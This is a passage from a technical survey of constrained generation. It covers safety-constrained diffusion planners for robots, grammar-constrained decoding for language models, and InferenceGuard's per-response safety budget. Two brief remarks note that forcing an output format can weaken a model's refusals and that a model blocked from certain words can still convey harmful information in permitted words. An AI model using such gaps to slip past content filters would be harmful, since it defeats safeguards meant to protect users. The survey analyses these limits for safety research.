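
Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network, so DiRecT looks only one step ahead and treats the network's current estimate as the finished plan. The shift by α times the correction is another approximation, which avoids running the network repeatedly inside the solver. Because of these approximations, there is no proof that DiRecT's plans follow the ideal distribution.

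An early estimate that averages a left and a right route is also a poor starting point for corrections. In the maze and multi-robot tests, DiRecT started correcting only halfway through denoising, which probably helps avoid this problem.

### Results in the maze

Giaretta and colleagues tested the method in Maze2D, a simulated maze in which a small ball has to reach a target. They added obstacles absent from the training data, in a broad and a narrow layout. The planner produced one complete route, and a simple controller steered the ball along it. Each method generated 100 plans per layout.

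The constraints covered the added obstacles and the ball's motion. For the motion, the researchers fitted a linear model to about four million recorded steps and required every step of the plan to match the model exactly. They used the solver IPOPT for projected diffusion, SafeDiffuser and DiRecT.

In the table, a plan is safe if its path avoids the obstacles, and a run is safe if the ball avoids them as it moves. The score measures progress on the task. The table shows the safest of SafeDiffuser's three variants.

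| Obstacles | Method | Safe plans | Safe runs | Score | Planning time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Unconstrained | 0% | 0% | 1.60 | 0.3 |
| Broad | Gradient guidance | 4% | 4% | 1.59 | 3.6 |
| Broad | Projected diffusion | 100% | 22% | 1.12 | 46.4 |
| Broad | SafeDiffuser | 100% | 52% | 0.91 | 486.6 |
| Broad | DiRecT | 100% | 97% | 1.50 | 17.7 |
| Narrow | Unconstrained | 0% | 0% | 1.60 | 0.3 |
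| Narrow | Gradient guidance | 0% | 0% | 1.62 | 3.6 |
| Narrow | Projected diffusion | 42% | 78% | 0.16 | 112.9 |
| Narrow | SafeDiffuser | 76% | 37% | 1.16 | 1,423.5 |
| Narrow | DiRecT | 100% | 94% | 1.62 | 98.1 |

DiRecT was by far the safest method and lost little or nothing in score. This safety required much longer planning, about 56 times as long as the unconstrained planner took with broad obstacles and about 300 times as long with narrow ones. A robot that takes 98 seconds to plan cannot respond in time to a person who walks into its path.

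Giaretta and colleagues adapted the competing methods to handle the motion constraint and ran them themselves, so the methods' designers might have got better results. SafeDiffuser used 256 denoising steps to DiRecT's 32, which accounts for some of the difference in time. All 100 plans in a layout had the same start, target and obstacles, so the figures show how reliably each method solves two problems, but not how well it would do in other mazes.

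### Safe plans that end in collisions

With broad obstacles, all of projected diffusion's plans satisfied the safety constraints, but 78 of the 100 runs hit an obstacle. Giaretta and colleagues explain that the method satisfies the constraints by moving plans far from the training data, and their figures show routes that pass through the maze's walls. The constraints did not include the walls because the network was supposed to have learned about them. A large correction can remove from a plan what the network learned, and the solver cannot restore it.

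Another method in the comparison, based on Lagrange multipliers, had the same problem, but worse. Its plans for the broad layout avoided every obstacle, but they jumped about so much that their average change in velocity was roughly ten thousand times that of DiRecT's plans, and only 17% of its runs were safe.

With narrow obstacles, 78% of projected diffusion's runs were safe, even though only 42% of its plans were. This may be because the ball usually got nowhere near the target (the score was 0.16), and a ball stuck behind a wall may never reach the obstacles. A system can therefore have a good safety rate because it fails at its task.

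The 58 unsafe plans have a different cause. The solver often found no permitted trajectory within its 200-iteration limit, so the method returned a plan that still broke the constraints.

All of DiRecT's failures in the maze happened during execution. Every plan avoided the obstacles, but the ball hit an obstacle in three of the runs with broad obstacles and six of the runs with narrow ones. The linear model of the ball's motion is slightly wrong at each step, and over hundreds of steps the ball can drift from the planned route even with a controller correcting it.

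Some of these failures were brief. In the broad layout, the three failed runs spent 38, 4 and 3 time steps inside an obstacle, the only breakdown that fits the mean and standard deviation Giaretta and colleagues report. With narrow obstacles, no run can have spent more than eight. A margin around each obstacle, like the constraint tightening in Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter, would probably have prevented the shallowest of these collisions, but it would have made the narrow gaps even harder to get through.

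Replanning during the run also reduces drift. In the robot-arm test, DiRecT planned 16 steps ahead, executed four and then planned again. All 100 runs reached the target and obeyed every constraint. Gradient guidance was safe in 88% of runs and projected diffusion in 77%, both much better than in the broad maze. DiRecT took 0.69 seconds to plan, compared with 0.22 for the unconstrained planner. With only 100 runs, DiRecT's true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

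### What the feasibility proposition proves

Giaretta and colleagues prove that DiRecT's final plan satisfies the constraints if the last subproblem has a feasible solution. This follows because the algorithm returns the solution of that subproblem, and that solution has to be in the constraint set S.

The same argument would apply to any method that ends with a projection, including one that ignores the constraints until the plan is finished. The proposition therefore doesn't explain why DiRecT does better than other methods. DiRecT's advantage is that its last correction tends to be small, so the plan stays close to what the network learned.

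The solver may also fail to find a feasible solution that exists. The multi-robot test shows how often this matters, because the researchers checked the generated plans directly, without a controller. A model trained on single robots had to produce routes for up to 20 robots at once, without collisions and within a speed limit. The program generated 128 candidate sets of routes for each of 100 starting arrangements on each of four maps.

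With 20 robots and the lowest speed limit, between 72% and 98% of DiRecT's candidates were safe, depending on the map. The rest were unsafe because the optimisation can leave some violations in place. The researchers wrote a faster solver for this test, which penalises violations instead of forbidding them and stops after a fixed number of rounds. By default, it runs five rounds and doubles the penalty each time, from 1 to 16.

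Checking a finished set of routes is easy, so a program can discard the unsafe candidates. On three of the maps, every starting arrangement had at least one safe candidate among the 128. On the fourth, which had no obstacles, 10 of the 100 arrangements had no safe candidate, so a real fleet would have needed a fallback.

In the same test, Giaretta and colleagues also tried a version that generated routes without constraints and applied the same solver once at the end, instead of correcting the plan during denoising. On a map with a central block that the robots had to circle, almost none of this version's candidates were safe with 20 robots at the lowest speed limit, compared with 95% for DiRecT. At the highest speed limit, both methods found at least one safe candidate for every arrangement. Applying the solver once took 10 seconds per batch at the lowest limit, while DiRecT took 127 seconds,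 so correcting during denoising is worth the extra time mainly when the constraints are tight.

In the last test, two simulated robots each pushed a T-shaped block, with a hard limit on speed and a soft cost that encouraged different routes. All of DiRecT's plans kept to the speed limit, compared with about 65% for an unconstrained policy. The average task score fell only slightly, from 0.928 to between 0.913 and 0.924. Projecting onto a speed limit is a convex problem, so this test was easier for the solver than avoiding collisions.

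Even when DiRecT solves its last subproblem successfully, the result applies only to the current plan. DiRecT has no terminal safe set like the one in Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter, so a robot that replans every few steps could follow a safe plan to a state from which no safe plan exists.

### Giving the solver a better start

Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *D-SafeMPC*, also worry about solver failure. They build on earlier planners that use MPC to project the trajectory at each denoising step. If the diffusion model provides a poor starting trajectory, the solver may not find a feasible one within its allotted iterations, especially when obstacles move or block routes in the training data.

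Their planner adds guidance before each projection. A control barrier function pushes the sample away from obstacles. A control Lyapunov function, which measures the remaining distance to a goal and has to shrink, pulls the sample towards that goal. The MPC solver then starts from this trajectory and enforces the hard constraints. Sayar and colleagues report better safety, success and planning efficiency than earlier methods in four simulated scenarios with a robot arm, and they also ran the planner on a physical arm.

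D-SafeMPC still projects the intermediate trajectories, a practice that Giaretta and colleagues criticise. But the two methods help the solver in similar ways. D-SafeMPC's guidance moves the trajectory closer to the permitted set before the solver starts, and DiRecT gives the solver a clean prediction that earlier corrections have already moved towards that set.

### Weighting whole plans

Sirigiri, Zhi and Ramos (2026), in *BayesFP*, replace the hard constraint with a change in probabilities. They aim to draw plans in proportion to

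p(x)·exp(βJ(x)),

where p(x) is the probability of plan x under the trained model, J(x) is a cost that includes penalties for violations, and β is a negative number. This is a soft constraint, so costly plans remain possible.

BayesFP generates several plans in parallel, guiding each one with the gradient of the cost. It also weights each plan to correct for the difference between the distribution that guidance produces and the intended one. It then favours the plans with the highest weights.

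The weights help most when a plan has parts that must fit together. In one simulated task, two robot arms passed an object to each other, and the researchers put a cylinder at the handover point. Ordinary gradient guidance often pushed the arms to opposite sides of the cylinder, so the handover failed. BayesFP scores each plan as a whole and can favour those in which both arms pass the cylinder on the same side. Both methods had collisions in 4% of runs, but BayesFP completed the task in 56% and ordinary guidance in 38%.

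Sirigiri and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that a plan is nearly feasible and nearly optimal. The bound improves as β becomes more negative and as the number of parallel plans grows. But it contains task-dependent constants, and without their values an engineer can't turn the bound into a failure rate for a given robot.

The method also needs the trained model to assign some probability to plans that satisfy the constraint. If it assigns almost none, the weights carry little information and BayesFP behaves like ordinary guidance. On one task π0.5 had never seen, taking mugs off a shelf, collisions with BayesFP rose from 1.1% to 9.9% of time steps, and success rose from 0% to 10%. The unguided robot may have collided less because it made less progress.

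BayesFP slows its base policy much less than DiRecT does. The slowdown is a factor of 1.25 to 2, and with π0.5 it means about 15 plans a second instead of 30. On a small physical robot arm with a mug in its way, BayesFP cut collisions from 98% of runs to 6%, while the success rate stayed at 100%.

### Choosing the noise instead of changing the plan

Some newer policies turn noise into a sequence of actions in a single run of the network, so they have no intermediate versions to guide or project. Chen and colleagues' system, INSPO, searches for noise that leads to safe actions. It starts with up to 32 noise samples, runs each through the network, predicts the resulting motion and adjusts the noise to reduce a penalty for violations. It then checks the actions the robot is about to execute and picks the passing sample whose noise has changed least.

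The actions always come from the trained network, so they are more likely to remain sensible than actions that a solver has edited. To keep the noise realistic, INSPO adds the penalty

(‖x‖²/d − 1)²,

where d is the number of values in the noise sample x. Random samples of this kind nearly always have a length close to √d. The penalty is only a rough test of realism, because a sample with one huge value and zeros everywhere else can also have the right length.

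In the block-pushing test with two obstacles, INSPO with 32 samples broke no constraints in 50 episodes and took 0.03 seconds per control step. Gradient guidance on a policy with 100 denoising steps took 0.89 seconds at its best setting and broke a constraint in 2% of episodes. INSPO's task score was 69.3, compared with 81.0 for the same policy without obstacles.

Chen and colleagues also tried projecting the finished actions. The corrected waypoints were all collision-free, but the robot still broke the constraint in 28% of episodes. Projection had put the waypoints right at the edge of the obstacles, and the controller could not follow them exactly. The maze had the same gap between plan and execution, which they concede INSPO does not eliminate either. On a physical arm that had to lift a block past an obstacle, INSPO succeeded in eight of ten attempts and collided in two, while the unsteered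 policy succeeded in two.

INSPO can only choose among behaviours the network already produces. If none of them satisfies the constraints, the search finds nothing to execute, and Chen and colleagues say the robot then needs a separate fail-safe mechanism.

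## Constrained decoding: language models that can only produce permitted text

A language model normally writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and never changes earlier tokens, unlike a diffusion planner, which revises its whole plan at every step and so can repair an early mistake. Constrained decoding blocks every token that could not lead to a permitted output, so the model cannot finish a text that breaks the rules. Developers mostly use it for output that another program has to read, such as JSON, a common format for structured data.

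### Keeping a checker in step with the text

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Constrained decoding adds a checker, a program that follows the text as it grows. Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024), in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, describe the loop that most methods share:

1. The checker reads the newest token and updates its record of where the text stands in the grammar.
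2. It works out which tokens may come next. This list is the mask.
3. The model computes its probabilities as usual, and the program sets the probability of every token outside the list to zero.
4. The program rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, picks a token and adds it to the text.
5. The loop ends when the program picks the end-of-text token, which the mask allows only once the text is complete.

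For simple rules, the checker can be a finite automaton, a set of states joined by arrows labelled with characters. An automaton for whole numbers moves to a "number" state when it reads a digit and stays there for each further digit. Because an automaton has a fixed number of states, it cannot match brackets nested to arbitrary depth. That requires a parser, which keeps a record of every grammar rule it has started but not finished.

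Suppose the grammar allows sums of whole numbers, with or without brackets, and the text so far is "(12". The automaton is partway through a number, and the parser has one bracket open. The mask then looks like this:

| Next token | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | It continues the number |
| ) | Yes | It closes the bracket |
| +( | Yes | It adds a plus sign and opens another bracket |
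| ( | No | A bracket cannot directly follow a number |
| End of text | No | The first bracket is still open |

The token "+(" contains two symbols of the grammar. A crude mask that checks for one symbol at a time would block it, forcing the model to write the same characters with tokens it would not normally choose. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues measured the effect with Mistral 7B, a small open model, on a JSON version of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Accuracy was 41.5% without a mask, 30.8% with a crude mask and 41.8% with a mask that allowed tokens like "+(".

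Checking tens of thousands of tokens at every step would be slow. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' system, DOMINO, follows every token from every automaton state in advance and stores the results, so at run time the parser only discards the branches that the grammar forbids. They report almost no slowdown, and in some cases nearly twice the normal speed because DOMINO can propose easily predicted tokens ahead of time. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) describes a method that does the advance computation 17.71 times faster than existing methods.

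### What the mask guarantees

Any completed text follows the grammar if the checker is correct and every partial text it allows has at least one valid ending. The second condition serves the same purpose as a vehicle's safe set, since a text can break no rule so far and still have no permitted ending. The guarantee does not depend on how well the model was trained.

Constrained decoding controls only the form of the text. A JSON grammar accepts a speed of either 3 or 300 for the warehouse cart. The designer can add a numerical limit to the grammar, but valid JSON can still contain a false statement or a harmful instruction. Forcing a format can also weaken a model's refusals, because a refusal in ordinary sentences may not fit the format.

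A grammar also cannot catch some formal errors. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) had models write configuration files in TOML, a simple format. Without a mask, Qwen-2.5-32B made errors in 102 of 1,000 files, and 66 of these set conflicting values for the same key, which a TOML grammar cannot detect.

Blocking words does not stop a model from expressing their meaning. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then blocked both words and allowed only ten substitutes, such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Qwen3.5-4B labelled 94.6% of the reviews correctly without restrictions and 85.8% with the substitutes. Nguyen and colleagues consider this promising for filtering prohibited content, since the model can still give a useful answer. But it is a problem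 for a filter meant to keep harmful information from getting out, because the model could convey that information in permitted words. Blocking a meaning requires assessing the text's content, for example with a learned safety cost, which InferenceGuard applies during decoding.

Every real system also limits the length of its outputs. If the model reaches the limit before finishing, the output is the beginning of a valid text, such as `{"speed": 2`, and the guarantee does not apply. The next character might have been a closing bracket or another digit, so the receiving program should reject the output and use a fallback. In the TOML test, 8.9% of Gemma-2-2B's outputs reached the limit of 512 tokens when a mask enforced the full grammar, and none did without the mask. This is probably because the mask stops the model from ending a file that is still invalid.

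For a simple grammar, the checker could compute the shortest valid ending at every step and block any token that leaves too little room for it. The text would then always be valid, though the model might have to cut its answer short. Similarly, MPC can require every plan to end in a safe state.

### How masking distorts the output

Masking also changes which of the valid texts the model is likely to write. Suppose a model begins with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Only 1% of the continuations after A are valid, but all continuations after B are. The mask allows A because some of its continuations are valid, so the program still picks A 90% of the time and then forces the text into the valid 1%.

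The conditioned distribution, which keeps the model's own proportions among the valid texts, picks A with probability

0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.083.

| | Original model | Masking | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid text that begins with A | 0.9% | 90% | 8.3% |
| Valid text that begins with B | 10% | 10% | 91.7% |
| Invalid text | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |

Measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, masking moves the model 4.1 nats from its original distribution, and conditioning moves it only 2.2.

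*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) defines both distributions formally. Let Zₜ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t. Masking turns the probability p(x) of a valid text into

p(x)/(Z₁Z₂…Z_T),

while conditioning divides every valid text by the same number. In the example, Z₂ is 0.01 after A and 1 after B, so masking multiplies the probability of valid texts after A by 100 and leaves those after B unchanged. The same distortion occurs in speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a language model by having a smaller one draft its tokens.

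Masking can strongly favour one string even when the model gives every string the same probability. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) uses an example in which a model writes five binary digits at random, and the grammar allows only 00000 and any string that starts with 1. Each of the 17 valid strings should have a probability of 1/17, but masking produces 00000 half the time, because the first digit is 0 half the time and only zeros can follow.

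*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case from code completion. A programmer using PyTorch 2.0, a machine-learning library, wants to compute the rank of a matrix. The model's most likely completion was `matrix_rank`, with a probability of 57.44%, but the function no longer exists under that name. The correct completion, `linalg.matrix_rank`, was second at 19.21%. Masking allowed the model to begin with "matrix", because other valid names start that way, and only then blocked "rank". This raised the probability of `matrix_power`, a different operation, from 0.20% to 57.70%, making it the most likely result.

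A mask can turn an obvious failure into a wrong answer that looks fine, because the program would run and a check for valid function names would miss the mistake.

### Going back to fix an earlier choice

To sample correctly, a program has to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the text will end up valid after that token. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls this chance expected future grammaticality. The chance is 0.01 for A and 1 for B. Computing it exactly would mean considering every possible continuation, so practical methods estimate it.

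Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, proposed ASAp, a method that starts by treating every continuation as valid. When it finds an invalid one, it subtracts that continuation's probability from the estimate for each earlier point in the text. The estimates become more accurate with more samples. But ASAp still finishes each sample by masking, which *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) identifies as the reason its output remains distorted. That paper's method, CARS, discards invalid samples and starts again, which keeps the distribution exact. It also avoids beginnings already found to be invalid.

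Starting again after each error can take a very long time. If every token has a 5% chance of being an error, only about one text in 169 reaches 100 tokens without one. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) introduces AprAD, a method that goes back only part of the way. After an error, AprAD lowers its probability estimates and reviews the text from the beginning. The more a token's probability has fallen, the more likely AprAD is to reject it, and it resumes writing at the first token it rejects. One error usually changes the estimates very little, so most of the text is kept. The result is only approximately right because AprAD reviews its earlier choices only after an error.

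Melcer and colleagues tested the methods by asking Mistral-7B-Instruct for short texts that avoid a given vowel. With plain masking, the model often began a word containing the banned letter and then had to misspell it. For example, when it had to explain how to tie a tie without using the letter "i", it described how to fold a "necktube". Four AI researchers rated the texts without knowing which method had produced them. The table gives averages over 25 prompts. The intent score reflects whether a text avoided the letter by choosing suitable words rather than by tricks such as misspelling.

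| Method | Quality (1–5) | Intent (1–3) | Model calls per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Masking | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1.00 |
| AprAD | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.20 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |

In this test, ASAp restarted after every error. It often produced only a word or two before it reached the limit of 2,000 model calls, which explains its low quality score.

Exactness takes much less computation when errors are rare. In another test, Python programs were not allowed to call functions that don't exist. On the 233 tasks where the choice of method changed at least one of StarCoder2-15B's answers, ASAp needed 1.56 model calls per token and AprAD needed 1.08. Both passed about 26% of the tests on the first attempt, compared with 22% for masking and 21% for no constraint.

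AdapTrack also backtracks, but it updates its estimates at every new position instead of waiting for an error. In the A and B example, suppose it picks A and then finds that only 1% of the continuations are valid. The correct probability of A falls from 90% to 8.3%, so it keeps A with probability 0.083/0.9, or about 9%, and otherwise switches to B. Overall, it chooses A about 8% of the time (0.9 × 0.09). In the PyTorch case, the probability of "matrix" fell from 60.46% to 0.55%, so AdapTrack nearly always went back and tried something else.

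Li and colleagues prove that AdapTrack preserves the model's relative probabilities among the sequences it has explored. It still treats every unexplored continuation as valid.

One test of AdapTrack used 419 functions that TensorFlow had moved to longer names. The checker had access to the library version in use, but the model did not. With the newer version, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B wrote the right name in 7.2% of cases without a mask, 18.4% with plain masking and 54.9% with AdapTrack. This set suits backtracking very well, because the valid name always starts differently from the one the model is most likely to write. On 1,000 real files from GitHub, the same model scored 21.7%, 35.6% and 49.3% under the same three conditions.

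AdapTrack made about 20% more model calls than masking with the older version of the library and 60% more with the newer one. Going back at most eight tokens gave most of the benefit. Running the checker also takes extra time, and for TypeScript programs it was too slow to check the whole vocabulary, so Li and colleagues had it check only the most likely tokens.

### Do format constraints hurt reasoning?

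An early study, *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), found signs that strict output formats hinder reasoning. It compared enforced JSON with looser instructions in the prompt and with free answers that a later step converted into the required format. For most models, the converted answers were almost as accurate as unrestricted ones. But in classification, enforced JSON clearly helped Gemini 1.5 Flash on DDXPlus, a medical diagnosis dataset, possibly because it narrowed the choice of answers.

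Nguyen and colleagues object that such comparisons change the prompt and expected format as well as the mask. They kept the prompt and format fixed and only switched the mask on or off. Ten open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters solved the problems, and an eleventh extracted answers in some of the tests.

They also prove that, for a fixed piece of reasoning, masking cannot make the correct answer less likely if that answer satisfies the constraint. Masking divides the answer's probability by Z₁Z₂…Z_T, which is never more than 1. The probability rises if the mask removes any token that could have led the model away from the correct answer.

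This result is compatible with the distortion because the proof compares masking with an unconstrained model whose invalid answers all count as wrong. If the correct answer begins with B, masking leaves its probability at 10%, while conditioning could raise it to as much as 92%.

In one task, the models had to join the last letters of four names. They reasoned freely and then gave the answer in JSON. The table shows their accuracy with no mask, with a mask for the JSON format, and with a mask that also required exactly four letters.

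| Model | No mask | JSON format | JSON format and four letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 50.1% | 63.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

Most of the gain came from the four-letter rule. In one response, the model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, then wrote "oya" as its answer. With the rule, it wrote "oyaa". A rule like this corrects mistakes the model makes in going from its reasoning to its answer, and it works because the designer knows something about what a correct answer looks like.

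Models that had to put their reasoning inside the JSON often did worse, as in the earlier research. The harder version of the task, with eight names, helps to show why. With reasoning inside the JSON, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 15.3% without a mask and 15.8% with a format mask. When it reasoned freely first, its accuracy was about seven points higher, at 22.4% and 22.8%. The mask made almost no difference in either case, and at least 99.7% of the answers were readable in all four settings.

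The evidence from other models is less clear. Gemma2-9B's score on GSM8K rose from 0% to 86.7% when Nguyen and colleagues added masks for the format and type of answer, but their scoring program could read only 0.2% of the unmasked answers. It rejected any response that put ordinary text before the JSON or wrapped it in code fences, even if the answer was right. A more lenient program could have recovered some of those answers without a mask.

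Constraining the reasoning itself is riskier. Accuracy falls to zero if the constraint excludes every line of reasoning that leads to the correct answer, and is perfect if it allows only good reasoning with the correct answer. Real constraints fall between these extremes, and the theory does not predict whether they help. Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step". On AIME 2026, a difficult mathematics contest, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 81.9% to 84.3% but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's from 62.2% to 55.6%.

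### When the checker rejects good programs

The proof fails if the constraint excludes the correct answer. This happens easily with constraints on meaning, such as types in a programming language. A value's type is, for example, number, text or true-or-false, and a type checker rejects a program that uses one type where another is required.

Biagiola and colleagues tested an existing type-based mask for the programming language TypeScript on six models and two sets of short programming problems. At the lowest temperature, where a model nearly always chooses its most likely token, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of the problems in HumanEval without the mask and 72.3% with it. Gemma-2-2B's score fell from 35.7% to 32.0% with the mask.

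One problem asks for the number of even and odd palindromes up to n, that is, numbers that read the same in both directions. Gemma-2-2B's unconstrained solution worked like this:

1. The main function goes through the numbers and calls `isPalindrome` on each one.
2. The program defines `isPalindrome` further down.

This is legal TypeScript, but the checker reads the program from the start and does not support calls to functions defined later in the program. After the model writes "is", the mask blocks "Palindrome", and the model completes the name as `isNaN`, a built-in test for "not a number". Both functions take a number and return true or false, so the program compiles, but it no longer looks for palindromes. For some problems, a forced choice like this sent the model into a loop that lasted until it reached the limit of 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds.

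The checker rejected 982 of the 4,231 programs that Gemma-2-2B wrote without a mask and that compiled correctly. Biagiola and colleagues trained models to write programs that the checker accepts. This raised Qwen-2.5-32B's score with the mask to 77.6%, but the retrained model scored 82.0% without it.

Li and colleagues used the same type checker after fixing several bugs. Qwen2.5 Coder 7B solved 65.4% of HumanEval problems without a mask, 64.2% with one and 69.2% with AdapTrack. Backtracking can therefore recover some of the loss, but it cannot produce a program that the checker rejects. On the other problem set, StarCoder2-7B solved more problems without a mask (56.7%) than with AdapTrack (54.4%).

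Biagiola and colleagues returned to TOML to find out how much a small gap in a grammar matters. They wrote a complete grammar and then removed one feature at a time. The table shows how often the output exactly matched the reference answer.

| Model | No mask | Complete grammar | No space allowed before "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
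| Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model most, because that model made the most syntax errors. Forbidding a single optional space did not change what a file could express, but it made the largest model hit the token or time limit in 97% of cases. Forbidding comments had no such effect. A designer could easily leave out that space by accident, so a new grammar needs testing on the text that the model would write without the grammar.

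### Rules for a robot's action tokens

Some robot models output their actions as tokens, so a mask can enforce rules on what the robot does. When the rules are temporal, like SanDRA's driving rules, an automaton tracks what has happened so far.

Suppose a robot must close a valve within three actions of opening it. Its tokens are "open", "close", "left", "right" and "wait", and each move covers one metre. Once the robot opens the valve, the checker tracks the number of actions left, k, and the distance to the valve in metres, d. The robot needs d moves to return and one action to close the valve, so the mask must keep d + 1 ≤ k.

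Just after opening the valve, the robot has k = 3 and d = 0. If the model chooses "right", then k = 2 and d = 1, which is still permitted. Another "right" would give k = 1 and d = 2, so the mask blocks it. The mask also blocks "wait", because the robot would be a metre away with one action left. It permits only "left", and then only "close". A mask that checked only whether the robot had already missed the deadline would have allowed the second "right", after which the robot could not have closed the valve in time.

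This calculation assumes that every action works. If the wheels slip on the way back, the robot is still a metre from the valve with one action left, even though the sequence of tokens obeys the rule. A checker that reads the robot's measured position would detect the problem, but by then no permitted token is left, and the robot needs a fallback such as shutting off the supply elsewhere.

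## A safety budget for each response: InferenceGuard

A mask can force a language model to write valid JSON, but no grammar separates harmful answers from harmless ones. To tell them apart, developers use a cost model, a neural network trained on human judgements to score how harmful a text is. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) turns this score into a constraint. Its system, InferenceGuard, gives each response a safety budget, the total safety cost it may accumulate, and searches for the most helpful response within that budget without changing the language model.

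### Writing as a series of decisions

A Markov decision process describes a task as a series of choices. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action, pays a cost and moves to a new state that depends only on the current state and the action. Text generation fits this description:

- The state is the prompt and all the tokens written so far.
- The action is the next token.
- The new state is the same text with that token added.
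- The task cost is zero until the text ends. It is then the negative of the response's helpfulness, as scored by a second network called a reward model.
- The safety cost cₜ can be above zero at any token, so a program can detect harm before the response is finished.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a limit on the safety cost. The usual version looks for the policy with the lowest expected task cost, subject to

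E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

Here d is the budget, E is the average over all the responses the policy might write, and γ is a discount factor that makes later costs count for less. Ji and colleagues set γ to 0.999, so a cost at the 128th token counts about 12% less than the same cost at the start.

A limit on the average cost does little to limit the cost of any single response. Responses meet a budget of 10 on average if one in a hundred has a cost of 1,000 and the others have a cost of 0. They also meet it if 99% exceed the budget slightly, with a cost of 10.1, and the rest have a cost of 0.1. Ji and colleagues therefore require each response's total cost to stay within d almost surely, meaning with probability 1.

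### Keeping track of the budget

To enforce a limit on each response, the program has to know how much of the budget is left. InferenceGuard adds this amount, z, to the state. It starts at d and changes with every token:

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ.

Without discounting, costs of 3, 4 and 5 reduce a budget of 10 to 7, then 3, then −2. With discounting, later costs count for less, so InferenceGuard divides the remaining budget by γ after subtracting each cost. If γ were 0.9, the same costs would leave 7.8, 4.2 and −0.9.

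If costs are never negative, a budget that has run out stays exhausted. The program can then replace the constraint with a penalty that makes the task cost infinite whenever z is zero or less. This turns the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard methods can handle because the state now contains everything the penalty depends on. Aivar Sootla and colleagues developed this technique for reinforcement learning in 2022.

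In practice, the program uses a large number n instead of infinity. This penalty is the same however far a response exceeds the budget, unlike the penalties on the cart's speed. If n is larger than any possible task cost, a response within the budget always ranks above one outside it.

A Lagrange multiplier can lead a program to exceed the budget or to be too cautious. Suppose the program picks the response with the highest value of reward minus 5 times cost, and the budget is 10. A response with reward 8 and cost 10.5 scores −44.5, and one with reward 2 and cost 9.5 scores −45.5, so the program picks the one that exceeds the budget. But a response with reward 9 and cost 2 scores −1 and loses to a useless one with reward 0 and cost 0, although both are well within the budget. With the tracker, the program would make the better choice in both cases.

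### Searching in blocks

Finding the best response exactly would mean considering every possible text. InferenceGuard instead samples short continuations from the language model and keeps the good ones. In the tests it worked like this:

1. The language model writes 128 candidate continuations of 32 tokens each.
2. The program scores each candidate. Any that it judges unsafe gets the penalty n.
3. If every candidate is unsafe, the program samples a second batch. This time it blocks each token that appeared at the same position in a failed candidate, which forces the model to try different wording.
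4. The program keeps the best 32 candidates and extends them in the same way, up to 128 tokens.
5. It returns the finished response with the best score.

Working in blocks gives the tracker alternatives to choose between. Ji and colleagues also tried adding the tracker to methods that pick one token at a time, but found that it had no influence until the budget ran out, when it was too late to recover.

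InferenceGuard can score an unfinished response in two ways. The simpler version applies the cost and reward models to the text so far. But an opening such as "Here are the steps" may receive a cost of zero and still lead to a harmful answer, so the other version adds a critic, a network that predicts how the response will end.

The critic reads the remaining budget and the language model's internal states, which the model already computes. The critic has about 0.7 billion parameters, a tenth as many as the language models in the tests. It has two outputs, which estimate the probability that some budget will be left at the end and the final task cost. If the estimated probability is 50% or less, the candidate gets the penalty.

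Ji and colleagues trained the critic on responses that the language model generated without guidance, five for each training prompt. The critic therefore predicts how the unguided model would finish a response, so it may reject an opening that the search could still have steered to a safe ending.

### The theorem on almost-sure safety

The theorem behind InferenceGuard has three premises:

- Safety costs are never negative.
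- An optimal policy exists for the problem with the infinite penalty.
- The expected cost of that policy is finite.

Under these premises, the optimal policy stays within the budget with probability 1. If it had any chance of exceeding the budget, that chance multiplied by an infinite penalty would make its expected cost infinite, which contradicts the third premise.

The theorem relies heavily on its third premise, which already implies that some policy never exceeds the budget. If every possible response to a prompt exceeded the budget, every policy would have an infinite expected cost and the theorem would not apply. A short refusal probably fits the budget for most prompts, but that depends on how the cost model scores refusals.

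A companion theorem justifies using the model's internal states instead of the text. If these states and the remaining budget determine the costs and what happens next, an optimal policy based on them is also optimal for the text, at least among policies that use only this information. Both theorems are about the optimal policy, so neither covers a search through 128 candidates.

### Results for Alpaca and Beaver

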